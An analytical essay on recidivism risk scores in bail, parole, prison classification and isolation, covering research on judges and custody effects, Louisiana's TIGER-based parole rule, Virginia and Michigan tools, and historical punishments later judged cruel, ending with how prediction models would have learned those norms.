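Defendants had gone to stricter or more lenient judges largely by chance, which let the researchers deal with the missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. The outcomes for the lenient judge's 90 are known because all of them really went free.

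Using the model's predictions to decide whom to jail could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mainly means failure to appear. The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, rather than adding only the next riskiest defendants.

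The results rest on several assumptions. Even lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers simulated how those people would have behaved if released, trying a range of possibilities. They also assumed that judges were trying to prevent the same outcomes that the model predicted. This is more plausible for bail than for sentencing, because the law limits what a bail judge may consider. The gains would appear only if judges followed the model.

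The results also don't carry over to every tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later study of the Public Safety Assessment that found the tool's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions.

Still, a better ranking of defendants by risk is valuable whatever one thinks about the harm of custody, because a city can use it to reduce crime without jailing more people, or to jail fewer people without increasing crime. The study's results don't settle whether New York should choose the 24.7% reduction in crime, the 41.9% reduction in jailing, or something in between, because that depends on *D* and *k*. A city that always used the better ranking only to reduce crime would jail as many people as before, even if that had been far too many.

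### How often a "high risk" flag is right

A tool can rank people well without identifying anyone likely to commit a violent crime, because violent crime by released defendants is rare. Pollanen puts the usual rate of violent rearrest before trial at 2 to 5%.

Suppose that police will rearrest 30 of 1,000 defendants for violence, and that a tool flags 40% of those 30 and 10% of the other 970. It flags 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so its flags are right 11% of the time. A court that jailed everyone flagged would hold about nine people for each violent arrest it prevented. Pollanen estimates that, across realistic rates, flags from current tools are right 8 to 17% of the time.

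The tool in this example is four times as likely to flag a person who goes on to commit violence as a person who doesn't. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and Pollanen estimates that current tools reach about 2 to 6. The earlier example set the cut-off at a quarter of flagged people going on to commit violence. A tool would need a ratio of 10.8 to meet it. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it leaves everyone in the same order.

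These figures are a serious problem for anyone who treats "high risk" as a sufficient reason for jail, but they are less decisive than they look. Some people in the flagged group are riskier than its average, and the rate of violence would be higher if it included unsolved crimes and the people whom judges had good reason to hold. If the true rate were 6% instead of 3%, a ratio of about 5 would be enough to reach 25%, which some current tools may achieve.

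Pollanen also compares the 11% with legal standards of proof. American federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is too dangerous to release, and federal judges in one survey put this standard at about 75% certainty. He offers this only as an analogy, and it is a loose one because the law sets no minimum chance of harm for a defendant to count as dangerous. A court could be 75% certain that a defendant has a one in five chance of hurting someone, and consider that chance high enough to call him dangerous.

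### What custody does to later offending

The term *k* is easy to forget because the later crimes happen after the case is over. The best evidence on it comes from studies of defendants whose detention depended on which judge they happened to get. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention in Philadelphia and Miami made conviction about 14 percentage points more likely and formal employment three to four years later about 9 points less likely.

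Detention had no clear net effect on crime. It prevented offences while people were in jail but increased their offending afterwards, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the rule's terms, *p* and *k* were about equal. If so, crime prevention could not justify holding these defendants if *D* has any positive value, however small.

Pollanen, citing the same study, reports that releasing such defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. At face value, that means about 200 detentions to prevent one violent crime. With *L* at 100, detention would be worthwhile only if each one did less than half a unit of harm, not 20. The result applies to defendants on whom judges disagree, so it is weak evidence about those whom every judge would hold. Detention also made people much more likely to come to court, a benefit that the crime figures don't include.

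Charles Loeffler and Daniel Nagin (2022) reviewed studies that compared defendants randomly assigned to different judges, or defendants who fell just above or below a cutoff in sentencing guidelines. Most studies of pretrial detention found that it increased later offending. Most studies of imprisonment after conviction found that it had little effect on reoffending. Those that did find an effect tended to show that imprisonment reduced reoffending where prisons emphasised rehabilitation and increased it where they did not.

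Damon Petrich and colleagues (2021) combined 116 studies and found that custody had no effect on reoffending or slightly increased it, compared with penalties such as probation. This is strong evidence against the idea that prison generally teaches people not to offend again, but weaker evidence about cause and effect, because many of the studies compared people who also differed in other ways.

So *k* varies between facilities. It is probably above zero for American jails, near zero for many prisons, and perhaps below zero for a prison with good treatment and training. If it is below zero, the cut-off for that prison should be somewhat lower.

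Jail might make people more likely to offend because they can lose jobs, housing and custody of their children while detained. Gold lists these consequences in *Jail as Injunction* and complains that courts ignore them when deciding whom to hold. *Research roundup*, a review by Nam-Sonenstein (2024) for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, argues that the damage begins on the first day. For example, a cleaner jailed for two days may lose her job because she missed two shifts.

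A positive *k* also raises a person's future scores. Laufer (2019) explores what happens when courts assess the same person repeatedly in *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis that found signs of such an effect in Philadelphia court records. Suppose a court jails a man with a 22% risk because it uses a cut-off of 15%. Jail raises his risk to 27%. The next time police arrest him, he is above even the correct cut-off of 25%, and his score seems to show that the court was right to jail him the first time.

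### How people value liberty against safety

The harm of custody is hard to measure because days in jail have no market price. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, therefore asked people to compare jail with crime directly, for example by saying how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a burglary.

The median answer was one day. Respondents considered three days in jail as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were similar across race, gender and social class. They were also similar among people who had been in jail or had been victims of crime, so they don't seem to come only from an exaggerated fear of jail.

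If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, then *D* equals *L* and the cut-off for a month's detention is at least 1. A court could not justify holding a defendant for the month even if he were certain to commit one such assault. Real risks are far lower, and in one study of COMPAS, police rearrested 2.5% of the highest-risk group for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of these people for a month to prevent one violent arrest. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who should be in jail on these grounds.

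This conclusion is too strong for the most serious crimes. Murder does much more harm than aggravated assault, and if it does fifty times as much, a 2% risk of it is enough to justify a month's detention, leaving *k* aside. A man who has bought a gun and told his former wife that he will shoot her could easily pose a greater risk than that. The survey's answers are a much stronger argument against jailing people to prevent burglaries and fist fights.

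A defender of detention can also argue that jail before trial often replaces prison later, since courts usually subtract the time served from the sentence. A month in jail now may add little to the total time in custody for a defendant who will certainly get two years. But a defendant who is acquitted or gets probation has no prison sentence to subtract that month from.

The hardest objection is that the survey gives equal weight to the detainee's and the victim's suffering, because respondents imagine themselves as both. Many people would give less weight to the suffering of a man accused of beating his wife than to hers. Stevenson and Mayson reply that a defendant is legally innocent and the state may not punish him before trial, so it may not discount his suffering either. But they admit that refusing to discount it sometimes seems unjust when someone has credibly accused him of threatening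 a particular person.

Equal weight is the better starting point for a tool that scores every defendant, because most have not threatened an identifiable victim and some are innocent. If a defendant has made a credible threat, the judge can consider it in that case without lowering the cut-off for everyone.

### Do judges already make the same trade-off?

Defenders of recidivism tools can agree with most of this and still prefer a score to no score. A judge without a score still has to guess how dangerous a defendant is and decide how much danger is too much. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin argues in *Just Algorithms* (2021) that judges make such predictions anyway, less accurately and in a way nobody can inspect, and that good tools could help keep low-risk people out of prison. Greenwood and Abrahamse similarly argued in 1982 that sentencing already depended on predicted risk, and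 that it mistakenly gave long sentences to more low-rate offenders than their scale would.

There is good evidence that judges use hidden rules. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After setting aside cases that no simple rule could explain, they found that a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants, could reproduce 75 to 100% of each magistrate's remaining decisions.

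But the magistrates followed different rules. They treated similar cases the same way as they had themselves 76% of the time, but the same way as a colleague only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. (The magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all the cases, so even random decisions at that rate would agree more than 55% of the time. The matched cases were probably closer calls than most.)

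A decision rule contains value judgments even when it is hidden. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (Williams, 2021) treats each magistrate as weighing how bad it is for a defendant to be unable to pay bail against how bad it is for a defendant to miss a court date, and infers the balance from the magistrate's decisions. The inference works only if magistrates decide this way, but it lets researchers estimate a judge's *D* even when the judge has never stated one.

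A risk score can help show whether a magistrate jailed someone because of a bad forecast or a harsh value judgment. Suppose two magistrates each jail a defendant whose real risk of future crime is 10%. One believes the risk is 40%, and the other knows it is 10% but thinks a month in jail is no great hardship. Their decisions look the same in the records. If both had seen an accurate score of 10%, the first might have released the defendant, and the second would have had to defend jailing someone at that level of risk. An appeal court, a newspaper or a legislature could then object.

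This is the best argument for the tools, and it depends on how courts use them. A form marked only "high risk" gives neither *p* nor *D*. Pollanen proposes that the form also include how often the flag is right and how many people a court would have to hold to prevent one violent offence. It would be better still to include the value that the cut-off implies for a month of the defendant's life, so that people who think it too low could argue for a higher one.

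Seeing a score may not improve judges' decisions. In the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, covering 1,891 cases, judges who saw the scores followed the tool's recommendations about 70% of the time. Yet they made about as many overly harsh and overly lenient decisions as judges who did not see the scores.

Judges may also have good reasons to depart from a score. Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of the decisions that no simple rule could explain, and found errors in the data, charges in other counties, or details that came up at the hearing but were not in the database. A tool restricted to the database would get some of those cases wrong. A cut-off that gives too little weight to liberty would also affect everyone the tool scores, not just the defendants who come before one magistrate, especially where a law attaches a consequence to the score.

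## How rules turn risk scores into parole refusals, security levels and isolation

Since August 2024, Louisiana's parole board has been allowed to release only prisoners whom a recidivism tool rates as low risk, with few exceptions. A few years earlier, the same tool had helped prisoners win parole.

### A tool for deciding who needs help

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Researchers at Louisiana State University and the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections developed the tool with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told the newsroom ProPublica in 2025 that the plan was for prisons to give high-risk people plenty of addiction counselling, therapy and job training so that they would stay out of trouble once free. The department also describes risk and needs assessment as the basis for planning each prisoner's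 rehabilitation.

TIGER replaced a list of 13 questions that had been right 62% of the time, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). The new tool drew on 15 years of records about more than 100,000 released prisoners, and LSU put its accuracy at 80% or more. About 42% of released people were returning to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right 58% of the time, only four percentage points less than the old tool. TIGER was a real improvement, though it could still be wrong about as many as one person in five.

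The parole board began to consider the scores in 2018, as one factor among many. Some prisoners benefited, including Theortric Givens, who left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of a low-risk score. Andrew Hundley, sentenced to life without parole for a murder he committed at 15, had already won release in 2016 with the help of a score the developers calculated specially for his hearing.

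Tools that measure needs as well as risk date from the late 1970s and were meant mostly to guide treatment. But Laufer points out that a model that identifies who will respond to treatment also identifies who won't, and a court could decide that those people are beyond hope and confine them. Louisiana can keep a prisoner confined because he isn't rated low risk, without finding that he is beyond hope.

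### What the 2024 law changed

Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) shows the old parole rules alongside the new ones. Before the change, a low-risk rating was one of several conditions for release by two votes out of three. A prisoner with a moderate rating could still get out if all three members of the panel agreed. Now every release needs a unanimous vote, and the prisoner must also meet five conditions:

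- no major disciplinary offence for 36 months (previously 12)
- 100 hours of pre-release classes, if his prison offers them
- drug treatment, if he needs it
- a course in literacy, basic education or job skills, or a high school equivalency certificate
- a low-risk rating

Of the requirements for parole, the one based on the TIGER score is the hardest for a prisoner to meet by his own efforts. He can take a course or stay out of trouble for three years, but he cannot change most of the facts that go into the score, which include his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, and any marijuana convictions or earlier parole revocations. According to ProPublica, the score counts nothing he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself.

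About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings in 2025, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically. A separate law, the Louisiana Legislature's *§574.22. Parole ineligibility* (2024), abolished parole for crimes committed on or after 1 August 2024, with exceptions mostly for people who were under 18 at the time. The score therefore mainly affects people already in prison for earlier crimes.

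The law requires a low-risk rating from any validated tool that the head of the corrections department approves, but it doesn't specify a cut-off score. The department could therefore make thousands of people eligible or ineligible by approving a tool with a different cut-off, without a vote in the legislature.

A cut-off that makes sense for counselling can be a bad one for parole. Giving counselling to a man who would have stayed out of trouble anyway wastes some money and a little of his time, but refusing him parole by mistake may keep him in prison for years longer. By the reasoning in the previous section, the cut-off for refusing parole should therefore be higher.

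### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Two months before Calvin Alexander's parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and he had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug crimes. His daughter had prepared a room for him in her New Orleans home. In prison he had learned a trade, started drug treatment and attended anger management classes, and he had a clean disciplinary record.

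Part of the reason was that Alexander had once violated his parole on a 1994 drug possession conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and past violations count heavily in the score. Alexander, who had about five years left to serve, told ProPublica that getting his score was "like walking into a brick wall".

Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. A court had given him 40 years for drug crimes and carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice. The warden praised his work on his addiction and noted that he kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member asked whether the tool might be wrong about him, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober and working full time as a truck driver.

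Allen's success doesn't show that his score was wrong. If 40 out of 100 people with a given rating reoffend, 60 do not, and Allen may be one of the 60. A hearing could help because a board may be able to use information that the score leaves out to tell some of the 60 from some of the 40.

Some evidence suggests that Louisiana's board could do this. In the state's 2023 figures, which ProPublica reported in January 2026, 22.2% of people released on parole had reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3% of people who served their full sentences. But the board may have picked people whom TIGER already rated as safe, and parole officers supervised them afterwards, so the gap can't show how much a hearing adds to the score.

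### The state's reasons

Governor Jeff Landry, a former police officer, argued that early release insults crime victims and sends dangerous people back to their neighbourhoods. Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said unrealistic applications were taking up the board's time and delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. The bill passed by 28 votes to 11 in the Senate and 72 to 31 in the House, according to LegiScan's *LA SB5* (2024).

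Landry's point about victims is serious, but it doesn't support a rule based on risk. If a robber deserves all 20 years of his sentence, he deserves them even if he will certainly never rob again. Abolishing parole for new crimes fits that view much better. A low-risk rule makes sense only if the aim is incapacitation, and then it matters whether a 70-year-old man in a wheelchair is still dangerous.

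ProPublica challenged McMath's claim, noting that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. This is a decent but incomplete reply, because hearings can fall while a backlog of applications grows. A low-risk rule would save the board time, but so would asking a board member to read the weakest applications first, which would have left Alexander with some chance.

The law also raises questions of fairness. The economist Megan Stevenson, who co-led the survey on how bad people think jail is compared with crime, told ProPublica that counting employment history makes poor people less eligible for parole than rich people. She also objected to counting drug convictions, because police arrest Black drug users more often than White ones. The legal scholar Sonja Starr argued that the law may be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime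 after it was committed, and the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence.

### Fewer hearings and fewer releases

The low-risk rule was still in force in January 2026, when ProPublica updated its figures. In Landry's first two years as governor, the board held 714 hearings and released 185 people. In the two years before, it held 1,785 hearings and released 858.

The tool accounts for only part of this fall. The board would have released about 343 people if only the number of hearings had dropped, to 714, and about 460 if only the release rate had dropped. Some of the fall in hearings came from the longer period of good behaviour that the law now requires. The board's director also pointed to a 2017 reform that had already let many nonviolent prisoners out, leaving fewer people to apply. The board confirmed that it had cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores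 between August and mid-December 2024, but that figure excludes anyone who never got a hearing date.

The board's release rate fell from 50% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, according to Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Louisiana’s Justice Reinvestment Reforms 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026), although one would expect it to rise if only low-risk prisoners can appear. Landry had appointed most of the board by then, and a single member can now block a release. In 1995, a judge sentenced Tyrone Charles to 50 years for an armed robbery he committed at 20. In 2025, when he was 53, one of three board members voted against his release, which kept him in prison. He had presumably been rated low-risk, so in his case the board member was harsher than the tool.

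Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) tightened the rules again by extending the 36-month requirement to several other routes to parole, and it kept the low-risk condition. But it created a separate route for immigrants whom the federal government wants to deport, and ProPublica reported that the board doesn't need a low-risk score to release them. At the first hearings, in August 2025, a panel released all nine men it considered, only one of whom was eligible for ordinary parole. One of the nine had served less than two years of a 13-year sentence for negligent homicide.

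The board's director said that parole for deportation was fundamentally different because these men would not return to the community. That distinction is fair if the goal is to protect people in Louisiana. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that early release insults victims, and Louisiana's decision to disregard a man's risk does not lower his risk to people in Honduras.

In May 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described the parole board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm. It cited a Crime and Justice Institute prediction that the rollback of parole would double the state's prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion for new prisons. So far the growth has been much slower, from 28,093 prisoners at the end of 2023 to 29,142 a year later. The full effect could take years to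 appear, though, because the state has only just begun to sentence people who can never apply for parole.

### Scores that keep people out of prison

Virginia, by contrast, uses a risk score to divert some people from prison. After abolishing parole in the 1990s, the state asked its sentencing commission to find drug and property offenders who could safely avoid prison. Officials add up points on a worksheet, and a low total leads to a recommendation for an alternative such as probation, while a higher total leaves the ordinary sentencing recommendation unchanged. Judges can ignore either recommendation.

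Virginia uses risk scores to lengthen some sentences as well as to shorten others. Under its tool for sex offenders, a high score raises the top of the recommended range by as much as 300%.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The university uses the term AI loosely, to describe a worksheet. Recommending alternatives to custody made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid it, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. The recommendations also shortened jail terms by an average of nearly a month.

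When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.7% if the judge chose jail. Yi-Jen Ho, who led the study, concluded that following the tool's advice reduces both incarceration and recidivism.

This comparison alone does not justify that conclusion, because judges did not choose at random whom to jail. In an invented example, 10% of low-risk offenders with a stable home reoffend, and 30% of those without one, whatever the judge does. The worksheet doesn't cover housing, but the judge hears about it in court. If 80% of the people she puts on probation have a stable home, but only 20% of those she jails do, then 14% of the probation group and 26% of the jailed group will reoffend. That gap is almost the same as the real one, even though jail changed nobody's behaviour in the example.

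Some of the real gap could still come from jail itself. Researchers could measure jail's effect by comparing people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off, because people one point apart are probably similar but would get different recommendations there. The study also suggests that judges weren't relying only on better information. They turned down recommended alternatives more often for Black offenders, who received jail terms about a month longer on average than similar White offenders.

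Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied the same state in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, with less encouraging results. The scores led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects roughly balanced. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear fall in incarceration or reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

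Their finding and the Tulane one can both be true. Low scores may well have helped some people while higher scores hurt others. Virginia's rule for nonviolent offenders never called for longer sentences, but a judge who sees that the tool did not recommend probation may take this as a warning.

Judges were also lenient with young offenders, who tend to get high scores because young people reoffend more. Although this was a mistake on a strict view of public safety, many judges think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 35-year-old man who does the same thing, and a forecast can't show whether they are right. This is a good reason not to treat every departure from a score as an error.

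Pennsylvania adopted a weaker rule. In 2010 its legislature asked the state sentencing commission to build a risk tool for judges. The commission worked on it for most of a decade, and critics attacked its drafts at public hearings, largely because they feared it would worsen racial disparities. The version adopted in 2019 advised judges to consider getting a fuller report on offenders with unusually low or high scores, but it did not recommend a sentence. This rule can lengthen or shorten a sentence, depending on what the report contains and how the judge interprets it.

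The federal prison system uses scores in a way that is closer to TIGER's original purpose. Congressional Research Service's *Risk and Needs Assessment in the Criminal Justice System* (2015) describes proposals to match prisoners to rehabilitation programmes and let some of them earn an earlier move out of prison by taking part. Congress passed a version of this in the First Step Act of 2018. Prisoners generally need a minimum or low risk level to use the credits they earn, a requirement similar to Louisiana's, but the federal tool counts recent misconduct and completed programmes, so prisoners have some power to lower their own scores.

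### How a score sets a security level

Most American prison systems also score people after they arrive, to decide how closely to guard them. Staff add up points for factors such as the seriousness of the crime, past escapes and recent fights, and the total suggests a security level, which staff can usually override. The level can affect living conditions in prison, but it doesn't directly change the length of the sentence.

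*SOP 213.11 Attachment 1* (2020), a simple form from Georgia's prison department, mixes facts with opinions. Three or more probation or parole revocations add 4 points, as do three or more felony convictions. An "openly hostile" attitude adds 8. One officer's opinion of a prisoner's manner can therefore count as much as his revocations and convictions together. A total of 26 points may be enough to raise his security level by one.

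A California experiment suggests that a prison's security level may affect prisoners' behavior less than one would expect. Officials took 561 men whose scores called for Level III, a fairly secure prison, and randomly sent some of them to Level I, the least secure. Scott Camp and Gerald Gaes found that the two groups were about equally likely to break prison rules. In a later study, they found that the men sent to Level III returned to prison after release at a rate 31% higher than those sent to Level I.

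This is unusually good evidence because the men were placed at random. It doesn't cover the most dangerous prisoners, because nobody would place them in Level I for an experiment. But for people near the middle of the scale, a higher security level may reduce their freedom and make the public slightly less safe.

A security level can also affect parole. Higher-security prisoners often have access to fewer classes and jobs, so they have less to show a board. Louisiana law requires the 100 hours of pre-release classes only if the prison offers them, but it has no similar exception for a prisoner who can't get into a literacy course or learn a trade.

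### Michigan's pilot

Michigan was due to start testing a new classification system in some of its men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The Daily Press article *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) confirms that the pilot is under way. The state had brought in Recidiviz, a non-profit that makes software for prison systems, in 2025. Cartwright's Newsweek article *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (2026) gives the most detail.

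Michigan has four ordinary security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. A prisoner's level helps determine how freely he can move around, how closely staff watch him and which activities he can join. Prisoners at lower levels can have more access to job training and college courses. Staff now enter information for the classification at scheduled intervals, but the new system is supposed to use up-to-date data continuously.

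Continuous updates could let a prisoner who has behaved well for six months move to a lower level sooner, which TIGER doesn't allow. But they could also move him to a higher level after one bad week, and he might find it hard to know which incident caused the change.

The state's reason is violence. In American prisons, assaults on staff rose by 77% and assaults between prisoners by 54% from 2019 to 2024, according to figures cited by the Michigan corrections department. Prisoners are often the victims, so keeping violent people apart from vulnerable ones is a good aim. But the figures are national and don't show how much of Michigan's violence came from putting people at the wrong security level.

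Reports differ on the expected benefit. Cartwright writes that officials expect predictions of future violence to become about 30% more accurate, while Daily Press describes the goal as cutting the risk of future violence by 30%. Suppose that 100 prisoners will assault someone next year and the present system identifies 40 of them. A system that was 30% better by this measure would identify 52, but assaults would fall only if staff then took effective action. Cutting violence by 30% would mean 30 fewer assaults for every 100 that would otherwise have happened.

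Cartwright notes that the state's announcement doesn't explain how officials arrived at the 30%. It also doesn't disclose what information the assessments use, whether staff can override them, or how the department will check for bias. Without the last two details, it would be hard for a prisoner to challenge his level or for anyone else to judge the pilot.

It isn't clear whether Michigan's classification tool is AI. Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI, but Michigan says only that the tool uses "evidence-based and historical data". Cartwright is right to be careful about this distinction, because the state's description could fit either a points sheet or a machine-learning model. For a prisoner who loses his place on a welding course, the consequences of a high score are more urgent.

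### From a security level to isolation

In some prisons, the highest security level is solitary confinement. When the US Supreme Court considered Ohio's system in *Wilkinson v. Austin* (2005), prisoners had levels from 1 to 5, and level 5 meant a "supermax" prison where men spent 23 hours a day alone in a cell. Men otherwise eligible for parole lost that eligibility while they were there, so one classification decision could both isolate a man and lengthen his time in custody.

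Ohio's form for sending a prisoner to the supermax covered his original crime, recent violence, escape attempts and gang membership. A committee then held a hearing, and more senior officials had to approve its recommendation. The Court decided that prisoners had a right to fair procedures before such a move, but that Ohio's procedures, which included notice of the reasons, a chance to respond and a yearly review, were good enough.

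Elsewhere, isolation usually requires a separate decision. A disciplinary officer may order 10 days for a fight, or a committee may isolate someone indefinitely because it considers him a threat. A prisoner disciplined for something he allegedly did can call a witness or argue that it was someone else, but he can't answer a forecast that he will probably hurt someone next year in the same way. If prisons start using predicted violence to decide on isolation, they will need another way for prisoners to challenge the decision, especially because isolation can do serious harm.

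California shows how a points system can put people in isolation without predicting anything. For years, the state isolated men indefinitely because staff had identified them as members of a prison gang, even if they had broken no other rule. Under rules that the state began testing in 2012, staff needed at least three pieces of evidence worth a total of 10 points to identify a member. The evidence could include a tattoo, a photograph or a letter. A 2015 legal settlement ended isolation for gang membership alone.

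New criteria can also get people out of isolation. In 2007, Mississippi was holding about 1,000 men in isolation at Parchman prison. After a lawsuit, the state adopted stricter criteria for keeping men there, based on serious misconduct, escape attempts and leading roles in gangs. Most of the men did not meet the criteria and moved to ordinary housing. Terry Kupers and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the changes, reported in 2009 that violence fell sharply.

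Most of those men had been in isolation because of a rule, and they left when Mississippi changed it. The feared surge in violence did not follow. The results can't be attributed entirely to the new criteria, though, because the state also added activities and mental health treatment at about the same time, and there was no comparison group.

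## Punishments that were lawful and later judged cruel

Mississippi emptied most of its isolation cells soon after it changed the rule for placing people in them. Other penal norms took decades to change, and people sentenced under them often stayed in prison afterwards. An AI system trained while such a norm was in force would have learned different things from it depending on the training material. A model that predicts criminal sentences learns from records of what officials did, while a language model also learns from what people wrote about those actions, including their complaints.

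### Isolation in Pennsylvania

Reformers in Philadelphia, many of them Quakers, introduced solitary confinement as a humane alternative to whipping, branding and the gallows. They tried it on a few prisoners in the 1790s, and Eastern State Penitentiary, which opened in 1829, applied it to every prisoner. Each man ate, worked and exercised alone for his whole term, and the reformers expected that quiet, labour and a Bible would lead him to repent.

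In 1821, before Eastern State opened, Auburn prison in New York put about 80 men in constant isolation without work. It gave up within two years, after some of them died or went mad. Dickens thought Eastern State's effect on the mind "immeasurably worse than any torture of the body". Weinreich's *A Torture Among Tortures* traces such objections back to the Roman historian Suetonius, who listed isolation among the cruelties of the emperor Tiberius. This history shows that written objections existed long before Philadelphia's reformers began, but it doesn't show what most people thought, because Weinreich wants to abolish the practice and collects its critics.

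Pennsylvania formally gave up the system in 1913, 84 years after Eastern State opened, although crowding had already forced staff to put men together.

A sentence predictor trained on Pennsylvania's court files in 1850 would have learned to predict years of solitary confinement for burglars, because an 1829 state law made isolation part of the sentences judges imposed. A system trained on Eastern State's own records would also have assigned every new prisoner to isolation. Those records could not have shown whether isolation did harm, because the prison held nobody any other way. A language model's training text would have included Dickens's criticism of the prison, but also the many writings of well-meaning reformers who supported isolation, so it is hard to guess which view its output would have favored.

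Prisons returned to isolation on a large scale after the Marion lockdown of 1983, citing safety instead of repentance. The legal scholar Judith Resnik points out that the US Supreme Court has required fair procedures before some severe punishments inside prison but has tolerated profound isolation itself.

### Whipping in Arkansas

In the 1960s, Arkansas prison staff used a heavy leather strap on men who refused to work or broke other rules. Winston Talley and other prisoners sued. In 1965 a federal judge declined to hold that whipping was always unconstitutional, but ordered the prison to stop until it had proper safeguards. The prison then wrote rules that limited a whipping to ten lashes and required a board of officials to approve it. In 1967 two more judges ruled that whipping could continue with better safeguards. An appeals court banned the strap altogether in 1968. In the court's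 opinion, Harry Blackmun, who later joined the Supreme Court, doubted that any rules could prevent abuse and noted that only two states still allowed the strap.

Resnik describes how lawyers at the whipping trial repeatedly asked officials whether they had felt "dispassionate" during the whippings, apparently because a calm whipping seemed more acceptable than an angry one. A program that chose the number of lashes would easily have passed that test.

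A program trained on Arkansas disciplinary records might have learned to order ten lashes for refusing to work. If it had been trained on records from all fifty states, it would hardly ever have ordered a whipping, and Arkansas would have looked like an outlier. The record contained two kinds of criticism: reformers had written against whipping since the eighteenth century, and most other states had stopped doing it. Developers who used only local data would have missed the second.

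The ban on whipping helped every prisoner at once, because whipping was not a sentence served over years. But Resnik found that violence continued in Arkansas prisons after the ban, and after a judge ruled that the prisons themselves were cruel and unusual.

### England's sentences without an end date

Parliament created imprisonment for public protection (IPP) in 2003, and courts in England and Wales began to impose it in 2005. The judge set a minimum term, called the tariff, and prisoners then stayed in prison until they satisfied the Parole Board that they were safe to release. Ministers intended IPP for dangerous people whose crimes did not merit a life sentence. According to the Justice Committee's *Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) sentences are irredeemably flawed* (2022), it reached much further because it covered anyone convicted of one of 96 offences who had an earlier conviction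 from a list of 153. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies (2025) counted 8,711 IPP sentences imposed by the courts.

IPP drew criticism almost immediately. The Parallel Parliament's *Imprisonment for Public Protection Sentences Debate* (2023) records that Parliament amended the sentence in 2008 in response, without much success. According to the Howard League, a penal reform charity, the Prime Minister, David Cameron, called it "unclear, inconsistent and uncertain" in 2011. Parliament abolished IPP in 2012, seven years after it came into use, but did not release or resentence the people already serving it.

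On 30 September 2026, 832 prisoners serving sentences of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) had never been released, down from 6,078 in June 2012, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026). Of those who had finished their tariffs, or minimum terms, about eight in ten had spent at least ten more years in prison. In 2022 the Justice Committee found 188 people in that position whose tariff was two years or less. Release doesn't end the sentence, because people remain on licence and can be returned to prison if they break its conditions. *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) counts another 1,415 IPP prisoners who were back in prison for breaking them at the end of June.

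Some of these prisoners may well be dangerous, and the government long refused to resentence them for this reason. In *Sentencing*, a minister's written answer to Parliament in May, Richards (2026) insisted that each prisoner must pass the Parole Board's test because the government would take no step that put victims or the public at risk. Three months later, a new Prime Minister promised to end the "injustice" of IPP during the current Parliament. If the never-released group keeps shrinking by 12% a year, as it did in the year to June, about 100 people will still be waiting for release in 2043.

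A sentence prediction model could easily have learned the early rule for imprisonment for public protection (IPP). Until 2008, the law required judges to presume that an offender with a relevant earlier conviction was dangerous, so the current offence and the earlier conviction settled many cases. The length of the sentence would have been harder to record. If a man had a tariff of two years and served fourteen, a dataset that listed the tariff as his sentence would show 24 months, a seventh of the time he served. Models trained on that dataset would understate the severity of IPP.

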